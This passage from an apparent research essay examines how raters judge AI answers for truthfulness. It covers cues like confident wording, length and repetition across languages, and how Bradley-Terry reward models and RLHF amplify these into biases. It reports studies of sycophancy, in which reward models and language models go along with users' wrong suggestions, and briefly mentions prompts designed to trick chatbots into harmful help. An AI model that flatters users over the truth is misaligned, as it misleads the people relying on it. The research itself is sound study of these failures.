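The totals should match only if no worker made errors in both directions, which is very unlikely, or if "size" means a worker's average error without its sign. On that measure, a worker who rates half the statements too high and half too low can get a perfect score. If the new study used the same measure, confident workers leaned further in one direction, usually upwards, but weren't necessarily wrong more often.

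A general tendency to give high ratings could produce much of this pattern. Workers who favour the upper end of any scale will overestimate the statements, report more confidence, like the speakers more and agree more strongly with pro-science claims. In the theory model, these workers would differ from others in the constant, not in any weight. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because workers with more trust in politics were, if anything, slightly less biased. Liking may also be an effect of the judgement, since a worker could warm to a speaker whose statement seems right. Attributing the same statement to different speakers would show whether liking the speaker changes the verdict.

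The workers who finished were also unusually persistent. Of the 2,742 people who started the task, 75% gave up and 14% failed a quality check, which left 11%.

People outside the United States also overestimate truthfulness. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (Dando, Sandham and colleagues, 2024), 217 native Arabic speakers each watched one of two interviews about an argument in which someone had damaged a laptop. The man in one interview told the truth, and the man in the other held information back. Observers leaned towards believing what they heard, and 79% of the verdicts on the truthful man were correct. When the researchers told observers to pay attention to how detailed the account was, accuracy fell to 23%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the study used only one liar and one truthful man, this result could be due to the particular interviews, for example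 if the liar happened to sound more detailed. The study had no comparison group from another culture, so it can't show whether Arabic speakers lean towards belief more or less than others do.

### One unsupported claim among ten

A rater checking an AI text has to turn judgements about many claims into one verdict. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied how raters do this when they judge whether a summary is faithful. A summary is usually defined as faithful if the source document supports everything in it, even if the source is wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspected that raters instead accept a summary when most of it is supported.

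Let sᵢ be 1 if the source supports sentence *i* and 0 if it doesn't. For a summary of *n* sentences, the two ways of scoring are:

strict score = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

average score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

If each sentence makes one claim, a text with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim has a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.9. A strict rater rejects it, while a rater who accepts any average score of at least 0.5 calls it faithful.

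Most collections of rated summaries label each summary as a whole but not its individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore had five language models judge every sentence. From these judgements they calculated a strict score, which a summary passes only if every sentence is supported, and an average score, which is the share of supported sentences. They then measured how well each score correlated with the human label. If raters are strict and the models make no mistakes, the strict score always matches the human label, giving a correlation of 1. The average score would correlate with the same labels at only 0.77 for ten-sentence summaries in which each sentence has a 90% chance of being supported. So if the average score correlates with the human labels at least as well as the strict score, the raters can't have been strict, provided that the models judge sentences accurately enough.

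The models' accuracy matters because one mistaken judgement can change the strict score from 1 to 0 but changes the average score of a ten-sentence summary by only 0.1. According to the researchers' formulas, a model that misjudges 10% of the sentences in this example gives correlations of 0.45 for the strict score and 0.48 for the average score, even if every rater is strict. The test stops working in this example when the model's error rate exceeds about 8%. This limit depends on the summaries' length and how many of their sentences the source supports.

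The table shows the results for four collections. The correlations are for the most accurate of the five models. The last two columns cover summaries that people had labelled "faithful" but in which all five models rejected at least one sentence. The researchers reviewed up to 25 of these from each collection.

| Collection | Strict score | Average score | Models for which the average did better | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence all five rejected | Rejected sentences with a confirmed error |
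|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The average score did clearly better in two collections, but neither is good evidence of how raters judge. HaluEval consists of reference summaries labelled "faithful" and deliberately flawed counterparts labelled "unfaithful", so its labels may not come from raters' verdicts. The researchers checked 25 summaries from AggreFact-Other and found that the usable sentences in each were nearly always all supported or all unsupported. A strict rater and an averaging rater would give almost all such summaries the same label, so averaging by raters can't explain much of the average score's advantage there.

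AggreFact-CNN has a similar problem. For several of its sources, annotators marked individual errors but gave no overall verdicts that could be averaged. Researchers later labelled a summary unfaithful if it contained any error. The models also may not have been accurate enough. Their estimated error rates were between 12% and 16%, below the limit of 17.5% for this collection. Zhang and colleagues write that the margins of error also lie below the limit, but in their table the upper ends are between 22% and 26%.

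Their additional test on single sentences is more relevant because people had judged each sentence as a whole. The researchers split about 10,000 sentences from two other collections into roughly five smaller claims each. The average score did better for all five models in both collections, but they don't report how often the models misjudged these smaller claims. When they checked 20 sentences that people had accepted and all five models had flagged, only nine contained a real error.

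Raters do pass texts that contain mistakes. They accepted one sentence stating that a resolution passed with unanimous support, though the source recorded only that the ayes had won. But a rater who passes such a sentence may have missed the mistake rather than forgiven it. Suppose a strict rater notices each error 60% of the time. She passes 40% of texts with one error and 16% of those with two, so her approval declines gradually as errors accumulate, much as an averaging rater's would. Showing raters the error and asking them again would separate these explanations, because those who had missed it should change their verdict, while those who think one error in ten is acceptable should not.

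Even if raters do average, their judgements would still fit the theory model, because giving every claim the same weight and accepting a text above some threshold is one standard for all texts, though a more lenient one than the instructions require. Raters who were strict about short texts but averaged over long ones would support the heuristics model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the effort of checking leads raters to rely on an overall impression. Yet the gap was smaller in DiverSumm, where summaries average more than eight sentences, than in AggreFact-Other, where they average about two. The collections differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

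### Longer answers and repeated claims

A reader who can't check an answer may treat its length as a sign of quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 US participants to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct, based on its explanation. Some participants saw the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were correct. Others saw explanations of three lengths, worded to express low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even when they were no more accurate.

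Under the strict rule, extra length should often reduce trust, because a longer answer usually makes more claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with three claims is entirely correct 86% of the time, and one with ten claims only 60%. But Steyvers and colleagues asked whether the answer to the question was correct, not whether every sentence of the explanation was, so trusting a longer explanation isn't obviously a mistake. People who can explain something at length often know more about it, and most participants lacked the expertise to judge the answer themselves.

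Both models can therefore explain the effect of length, just as they can explain why a rater without an atlas relies on confidence. A better test would be to tell participants whether the answer is correct and then ask them how truthful it is. If longer explanations still got higher ratings, readers would not just be using length to guess whether the answer is correct. In the stories about Steve, conviction had a large effect on participants' use of "knows" even though they knew whether the claim was true, so a similar result for length would not be surprising.

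Participants also made good use of confident wording when it was informative. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, participants estimated the answers' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in the study are old, but there is little reason to think readers now react differently to length.

Readers who get help with checking claims are still confident in their mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with the help of retrieved passages, AI explanations or both. Their average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The time they took barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10). This offers little support for the idea that more care would remove the errors, although people may also spend longer on harder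 claims, which could hide a benefit of taking more time.

Repetition is another possible cue. Soprano describes the illusory truth effect as people's tendency to perceive a statement as true because it is easy to process or because they have met it several times. He lists it among 39 biases that might affect fact-checking but did not measure it in his experiment. It could matter in AI training because raters often see several answers to the same question. If four out of nine answers name Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu, the claim may feel familiar by the fourth. A rater could also reason that several sources agree, which is good evidence when the sources are independent, but answers from the same model are not. To measure the effect of familiarity alone, researchers would have to repeat a claim while making clear that it comes from the same source each time. Doing so in several countries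 would show whether the size of the effect differs between them.

### The same reader in two languages

Confident wording is the best cue for comparing cultures, because researchers have tested it on the same people in different languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual participants each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. As in the experiment with Marvin, they read only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later.

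In every language, participants relied on strong expressions of certainty more often than on moderate or weak ones, but the size of the difference varied. Japanese participants relied more on answers with any expression of confidence or doubt, including hedged ones, when they read them in Japanese than in English. German participants relied less on strong expressions in German than in English. The table shows how often participants relied on strong expressions, how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used them in a separate test, and the product of the two, which Rathi and colleagues call overreliance risk.

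| Language | Reliance on strong expressions | GPT-4o wrong when using them | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (all participants) | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese is nearly 1.6 times the English figure, but readers' behaviour explains less than half of the difference. Reliance was 1.19 times as high, and GPT-4o's error rate was 1.32 times as high. The calculation covers only answers with strong expressions, which are less typical of Japanese, where 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak. It therefore doesn't show how often Japanese readers rely on wrong answers overall.

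For folk epistemology, it is useful to compare one person's choices in two languages. In the cultural version of the theory model, the weights depend on the participant's culture, which does not change during a session. A Japanese participant should therefore give confidence the same weight in English and Japanese, provided that the expressions mean the same in both languages.

Rathi and colleagues cite research that Japanese speakers routinely hedge, so a hedge in Japanese is weaker evidence of doubt, and a reader who discounts it is interpreting the speaker correctly. People probably share a cue, the speaker's apparent certainty, but languages differ in which words express it.

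The same category can also contain expressions of different strength in different languages. Independent annotators for each language sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong. Among the most common ones, they labelled the Japanese for "I think it's X" as weak and the French for the same phrase as moderate. Typical weak expressions in English were "It could be X" and "It might be X", which most English speakers would find more doubtful than "I think". If the experiment's weak expressions followed the same pattern, participants may have relied more on Japanese hedges because these expressed less doubt.

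This explanation is incomplete, because participants also relied more on strong expressions of certainty when they were in Japanese. Certainty may impress readers more in a language where people seldom express it. Or participants may be readier to rely on an assistant when reading Japanese, however confident it sounds. Reading Japanese could also prompt different habits of judgement, which would be consistent with the heuristics model.

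Researchers could find out by asking participants to rate how sure the assistant sounds, from 0 to 100, before they decide whether to rely on it. If English and Japanese expressions with the same score lead to the same reliance, the languages differ only in their wording. If the log-odds of reliance are higher in Japanese by the same amount at every score, the constant has changed. If the gap varies with the score, the weight of confidence has changed.

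The experiment has other limits. Relying on an answer isn't quite the same as judging it true, and a participant may accept a doubtful answer to avoid looking it up. Advanced bilinguals might carry habits from one language into the other, which would hide differences between monolingual speakers of the two languages. Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of this part of the study because the models rarely hedged in it.

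### Which model the ratings favour

The ratings fit shared cues better than separate cultural theories. Confident wording increased reliance in all four languages, and the differences in strength appeared within the same people, which culture can't easily explain. This support is modest because three of the languages are European and the main studies of length and of political statements tested only people in the United States.

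It is harder to choose between a universal theory and shared heuristics, because both allow for the finding that length, confidence and perhaps liking for the speaker affect people who don't know the answer. Soprano's workers could look for evidence, but their verdicts don't show whether each worker used it or relied on an impression. None of these experiments gave the same readers the facts in some cases and withheld them in others, so none shows whether the cues stop mattering once readers know the truth.

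The missing experiment would have each rater judge many answers, and raters from several cultures would all judge the same ones. Each answer could be correct or wrong, confident or hedged, and short or long, which makes eight versions. The longer versions should add background that raters already know to be true, so that they don't introduce new claims to doubt. Speakers of each language should first rate how sure the confident and hedged wording sounds, so that "confident" is equally strong in every language. Researchers would tell raters the correct answer for half the items.

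If raters share a theory in which only truth matters, confidence and length should not affect their ratings of items where they know the answer. If these cues still affect those ratings, the same weights everywhere would favour a universal theory, and weights that differ only between countries would favour cultural ones. Weights that change with the topic, or with whether raters expect someone to check their work, would favour the heuristics model. The analysis would have to let the weight of each cue vary by country, as with luck in the Gettier experiments, and also by topic and rater.

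## What a reward model learns from ratings of truthfulness

A company that collects ratings sees which answer each rater chose, but not whether she applied her culture's criteria, criteria that everyone shares, or a rule of thumb. Each of these affects a reward model differently, as a few invented numbers can show.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn raters' choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers to the same question, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

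P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward, so the difference is the log-odds that a rater chooses A. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 60% of a very large number of raters prefer the Port Vila answer to the Luganville answer, the learned difference for that pair should be log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

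A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference in reward between answers. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes none of the predictions. The constant in the theory model therefore drops out. Mandarin speakers in Reuter's experiment seemed readier than English speakers to call any answer true, but that readiness would raise both answers in a pair equally, so it would not affect which one they chose. A difference in weights, such as how much a hedge counts against an answer, does affect the choice and therefore the reward.

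### When raters come from two cultures

Suppose that two answers both name Port Vila and only one of them has a hedge. In one culture, people favour the hedged answer with log-odds of +1, so 73.1% choose it. In another, they disfavour it with log-odds of −1, so 26.9% choose it. If 60% of the raters come from the first culture and 40% from the second, the pooled preference for the hedged answer is:

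0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 26.9% = 54.6%

The reward model learns a difference of about 0.19, the log-odds of 54.6%. This represents neither group, because the first culture's preference is about five times as strong and the second culture's is the opposite. If the reward model also received each rater's culture, it could learn a difference of +1 for the first group and −1 for the second.

The last step of training can turn the small difference in reward, 0.19, into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and β is 10, the hedged answer will make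 up more than 85% of the model's replies afterwards. Because a slim majority of raters preferred that answer, people in the second culture will mostly get the kind they like less.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general result about ratings like these. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. A rater's culture is hidden context if the company pools everyone's ratings anonymously. Her interpretation of "truthful" and whether she had time to look anything up are also hidden context.

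A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival ranked below them on a ballot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an option can lose under this rule even if it would beat every other option head-to-head.

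Suppose raters compare three answers. Sixty percent of them want correct answers and prefer them without a hedge. The other 40% distrust unhedged answers so much that they rank a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged correct one.

| Answer | Rank among the 60% | Rank among the 40% | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Port Vila" | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| "I think it's Port Vila" | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
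| "I think it's Luganville" | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

Sixty percent of raters prefer the plain correct answer to either of the others, yet the hedged correct answer gets the highest reward. The fitted rewards imply that only about 42% prefer the plain answer to the hedged one. If the company had left out the wrong answer about Luganville, which neither group ranks first, the plain answer would have received the highest reward.

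The proof assumes unlimited ratings, that any two answers are equally likely to be compared, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer its own score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous number of answers and changes while a company is still collecting ratings. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of an effect well but its size poorly.

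An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the same kind of compromise in real ratings. They used a public data set from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and half by how harmless. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so in 3.7%. A model trained on both sets did so in 25.1%, which fits neither instruction well. If some raters read "truthful" one way and some another, their ratings would similarly mix two criteria, but the company would have no record of which raters had used which.

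Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited data, no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons with hidden context. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit enormously, but each of their choices counts only as much as anyone else's.

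### When raters go by confidence because they cannot check

Under the heuristics model, the quality of ratings depends mostly on whether the situation lets raters use a good rule. Suppose every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer. In half the pairs, raters can check the facts and choose the correct answer 90% of the time. In the other half they can't, so they judge by how confident each answer sounds. Because the wrong answer usually sounds more confident, they choose the correct one only 30% of the time.

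A reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds of pair will learn from the average, which is 60%, and give the correct answer an advantage of 0.41 everywhere, including in the pairs where most raters chose wrongly. A reward model that can detect which facts raters are able to check, perhaps from the topic, will learn an advantage of 2.20 for the correct answer where raters can check and −0.85 where they can't.

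The second reward model predicts ratings better. It gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose in 90% of checkable pairs and 70% of the others, or 80% overall, compared with 60% for the first. A developer who compared the two on new ratings would therefore pick the second. But the first scores the correct answer higher in every pair, while the second does so in only half of them, because training rewards predicting raters' choices accurately and raters mostly choose falsehoods in the other half.

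The first reward model's perfect record depends on the generous assumptions that it can recognise correct answers and that it ignores their wording. To relax the second assumption, suppose that each pair has one confident and one hedged answer, that the confident one is wrong in 70% of pairs, and that raters who can't check always choose it. When the hedged answer is correct, 90% of the raters who can check choose it, which is 45% of all raters. A reward model that considers wording but not checkability will therefore score the confident wrong answer higher in every such pair. Its weights are about 1.4 for correctness and 1.6 for confidence.

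| What the reward model takes into account | Agrees with the rater | Scores the correct answer higher |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 60% | 100% |
| Correctness and wording | 67% | 30% |
| Correctness and checkability | 80% | 50% |
| All three | 95% | 65% |

The last reward model in the table is a better guide to truth than the two above it, so better prediction doesn't make a reward model steadily worse. But the last model still doesn't get back to 100%, because raters preferred some falsehoods and the model is trained to match their ratings.

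Knowing the raters' cultures would not help here. If raters in every group go by confidence when they can't check an answer, every group chooses the correct answer 30% of the time, and a reward model that receives each rater's country will learn the same value, −0.85, for every group. Knowing the country would help only if groups used the confidence rule at different rates, and even then it would show which ratings to trust less, not which answers were true. The experiments on confident wording found that readers in all four languages relied on it, so groups could realistically share this error.

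The last step of training makes the error much worse. With β at 10, an answer that starts out as likely as its rival but scores 0.85 lower ends up with a probability of about 0.02%. The language model would almost never give the correct answer to questions that raters couldn't check.

### When raters share a standard and make mistakes

If a universal theory is right and raters just misapply it now and then, collecting more ratings will correct errors due to chance, but it will reinforce errors that most raters make. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the correct answer. The majority of three raters will be right 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 will be right 98% of the time. If each rater's chance is 30%, the majority of three will be right 22% of the time and the majority of 101 practically never.

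*RewardUQ* (2026) similarly distinguishes between uncertainty from training on a limited set of ratings and uncertainty in the preferences themselves. Collecting more ratings reduces only the first kind. A developer can't tell from an ordinary reward model's score whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or very few.

Guessing also pulls preferences towards 50%, as it does with answers to vignettes, and more ratings can't undo that. If attentive raters choose the correct answer 95% of the time but a fifth of all ratings are guesses, 86% of ratings will favour the correct answer, and the learned difference in reward will settle at about 1.8 instead of 2.9. This does little harm if guessing is equally common for all answers, because the order stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average values when the errors are independent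 and follow the same distribution for every answer, provided the distribution isn't too unusual.

If raters make more errors on some answers than on others, the ranking can change even though nobody is biased. For example, suppose a question about the capital of Vanuatu gets three replies. One is a long paragraph that correctly ends with Port Vila, one says only that the capital is on the island of Efate, and one says "Luganville". Everyone who reads them properly ranks them in that order. But whenever a pair includes the long reply, 70% of raters don't finish it and pick at random. The long reply then wins 65% of its comparisons with each of the others. The vague reply wins 35% of its comparisons with the long one and all of those with "Luganville", an average of 67.5%. The vague reply therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters preferred the long one to it, and collecting more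 ratings would not change this.

Lamparth and colleagues describe another limit that applies even to perfect raters. Many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, so a feature with no real value may be impossible to tell apart from one that matters. If every correct answer in the training data also sounds confident, no one can tell from the ratings whether raters valued correctness or confidence. The reward model could learn to reward either, and the difference would appear only when it scored a correct but hedged answer.

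### How current reward models treat confidence

*One Bias After Another* found that all five of the reward models it tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. It also measured the effects of length and of agreement with the user. Three of the five belong to the Skywork series and share a training procedure, but one starts from the language model Llama with 8 billion parameters, and the other two start from Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth, from the research institute AllenAI, also starts from Llama. The fifth is older and starts from DeBERTa, a much weaker model.

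| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge | Chose the correct answer: concise | Chose the correct answer: wordy | Went along with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 points | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 31 points | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23 points | 84.9% | 71.0% | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27 points | 75.2% | 67.7% | 31% |
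| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 23 points | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58% |

The researchers tested hedging on four collections of questions, from school mathematics to general knowledge, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. It is reasonable to prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, but it is a mistake to score a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Reward models made this mistake more than half the time in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and collection.

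The reward models mostly scored answers as if plain wording earned a large fixed bonus. On general knowledge, the Skywork model based on Llama scored the plain version of the correct answer higher 99.7% of the time when it could pick the correct answer itself, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. A model that rewarded confidence only where it was warranted should show a clear difference between the two rates. On one collection, the AllenAI model did, with rates of 85% and 24%, so the pattern isn't inevitable.

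The results for mathematics fit the example about checkability badly. If raters go by confidence only where they can't check, hedges should matter least in arithmetic. Yet all five reward models were most likely to score a plain wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge on mathematical questions. Perhaps raters find "I'm not entirely sure" more out of place in a calculation than in a reply about history, or the preference may come from something other than raters. A strong preference for plain wording therefore isn't enough to show that raters were using a confidence rule.

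### Length, lists and jargon

The DeBERTa model shows the usual bias towards longer answers. It did no better than chance at choosing a concise correct solution to a mathematics problem over a wrong one of about the same length. When a language model expanded the correct solution to nearly three times its length, DeBERTa chose it 83.7% of the time.

The four newer reward models, by contrast, became less accurate when the correct solution was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and *One Bias After Another* attributes the reversal to this correction. Human readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more, so nobody could infer that habit from these four models. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can also strengthen another.

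In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, lists, technical jargon or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. They also scored the pairs with four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork data set. On average, the exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of the three people in more than half of the pairs.

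The data that trained these reward models contained much milder preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it, and the answer laid out as a list 65.5% of the time when only one was. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small imbalances in ratings.

Part of this magnification comes from counting wins, which hides how small the difference in reward is. If 54.4% of raters favour jargon, a reward model that learns this exactly will give jargon a reward advantage of about 0.18. In pairs that differ only in jargon, it will then score the jargon-filled answer higher every time. The majority of three raters would favour that answer in about 57% of pairs, so the model would still disagree with them in 43%. Counting wins can't explain all of the magnification, because the people in the test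 mildly disliked the features, while the raters behind the training data mildly liked at least two of them. The test answers were deliberately overdone, however, and someone who likes a few technical terms may well object to "hemodynamic homeostasis" in a reply about exercise.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with what a user believes even when it's wrong. An early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), looked for its source in the helpfulness half of the Anthropic data. It described pairs of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices with the others held constant. Raters were somewhat more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. They were also somewhat more likely to choose truthful answers, so the two preferences conflicted when the user was mistaken.

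*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrowed the first finding by taking into account whether the user's claim was valid in three sets of ratings. Preferred answers validated the user slightly more on average, but ties were common and the effect varied in size between data sets. The largest differences often appeared where agreeing was appropriate. Raters who reward agreement with a user who is right may be rewarding truth, so the average preference for agreement overstates how much they value flattery.

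Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' preferences give agreement a higher average reward than correction. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters well, the result depends on the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A few cases where nearly everyone recognises a serious error can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for politeness, even when most raters favour agreement on average. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, but in the tenth only 1% do, because the user's mistake is dangerous. On average, 54% of raters favour agreement, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so correction gets a slightly higher average reward.

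To test this in practice, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the rest. This supports the claim that the reward drives the change, though the answers used to measure the reward were generated under instructions to agree or disagree and may not be typical.

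*One Bias After Another* used a stricter test, because it included only questions that a reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. The last column of the table on the five reward models shows how often each model then followed a user's wrong suggestion. Some of these switches may have had little to do with the user's opinion. DeBERTa chose the correct answer every time without a suggestion but only 60% of the time when the user suggested that answer, so any change to the question seems to make its choices less reliable. The larger Qwen model chose the correct answer 96% of the time when the user suggested it, so the 24% of cases in which it followed a wrong suggestion are better evidence of sycophancy.

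Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters favour agreement because they find it more supportive, and others because they share the user's misconception and think the agreeing answer is true. They predict more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they didn't test this. In terms of the models of lay judgement, a rater who shares the misconception could be applying a sound theory of truth to a false belief. A rater who knows the user is wrong and still rewards agreement is either using another rule or judging something other than truth.

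### Ratings or the pretrained model?

Some of these preferences may predate the ratings. Developers usually build a reward model by starting with a language model that has already learned from huge amounts of text, then training it further on comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the original model still influences the reward model. It used ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, to score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

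Reward models based on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The language models they were built from showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many didn't close the gap between Qwen and the other two. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's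 training method may have helped preserve the original models' tendencies.

These experiments concern values, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is neither true nor false. They show that identical ratings can produce different reward models, but not that a preference for confident wording comes from pretraining. Christian and colleagues could test that with the same method by comparing the probabilities the original models give to plain and hedged versions of the same answer.

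The table of five reward models allows a rough comparison between the effects of the training and the original model. Replacing Llama with the larger Qwen, while keeping the Skywork training, changes the penalty for hedging by 4 percentage points, the accuracy lost to wordiness by 6 and the rate of going along with wrong suggestions by 7. Keeping Llama and replacing the Skywork training with AllenAI's changes the same three measures by about 4, 18 and 28 points. The training seems to matter more than the original model for wordiness and going along with wrong suggestions. Neither makes much difference to the hedging penalty. Size also matters. After the same training, the small Qwen model went along with wrong suggestions nearly twice as often as the large one.

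This comparison includes only one reward model of each kind, and the two training procedures differ in more than their ratings. It also does little to explain why all the reward models penalize hedges. Raters everywhere could dislike hedges, or the original models could all have learned from similar text in which confident statements are the norm.

The evidence therefore supports the view that ratings and pretraining both contribute, but it doesn't show how much each does. Ratings contain measurable preferences for lists, jargon and agreement. Some effects of pretraining remain even after training on tens of thousands of comparisons. The reversed length bias shows that developers' choices about which ratings to keep can outweigh raters' original preferences.

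An experiment could estimate how much of a reward model's preference for confident answers comes from raters and how much comes from pretraining. Two groups of raters would compare the same pairs of answers, one group knowing the correct answer and the other having no way to check. Researchers would then train reward models on each group's ratings, starting from several language models. If the penalty for hedged correct answers were much larger after training on the second group's ratings, the raters' reliance on confidence would be an important cause. If the penalty were about the same for both sets of ratings but varied with the starting model, pretraining would be the better explanation.

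## Changes to rating and training that each model recommends

A company that wants a more truthful language model can change who rates the model's answers, what it asks them, how it corrects their ratings, or whether it uses raters at all. The right choice depends on how lay judgement works, because a change that helps if one account is correct can do harm if another is.

### Rewards for groups and individuals

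If cultures hold different theories of truth, a single reward model learns a compromise that may suit nobody, as it did with the two groups who disagreed about hedges. The obvious fix is to recruit raters from many countries and learn a reward for each group. A developer can give the reward model the rater's country as an input, or learn one shared reward and add a small adjustment for each person.

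Two public data sets show how much preferences differ. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries wrote their own questions and scored answers from up to four of 21 language models. The models' rankings varied by region. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. However, rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy, and regions are a crude proxy for cultures. For example, 94% of the participants from the Middle East were from Israel.

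Most of this variation probably concerns taste and values. Kirk and colleagues steered participants towards values or controversy in two of the three types of conversation, so questions about abortion and religion were common and simple factual questions were not. When participants rated the importance of various qualities in an AI model, giving factual answers averaged 89 out of 100, with fairly little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and opinions ranged widely.

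People who agree that accuracy matters may still disagree about what it requires. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale take these as different and possibly incompatible ideas of what makes a claim credible. But someone who wants sources and someone who wants experts may both want to know what the world is like, and differ only in how they would find out. Either way, these are differences between individuals, and a cultural theory could explain them only if they varied by culture.

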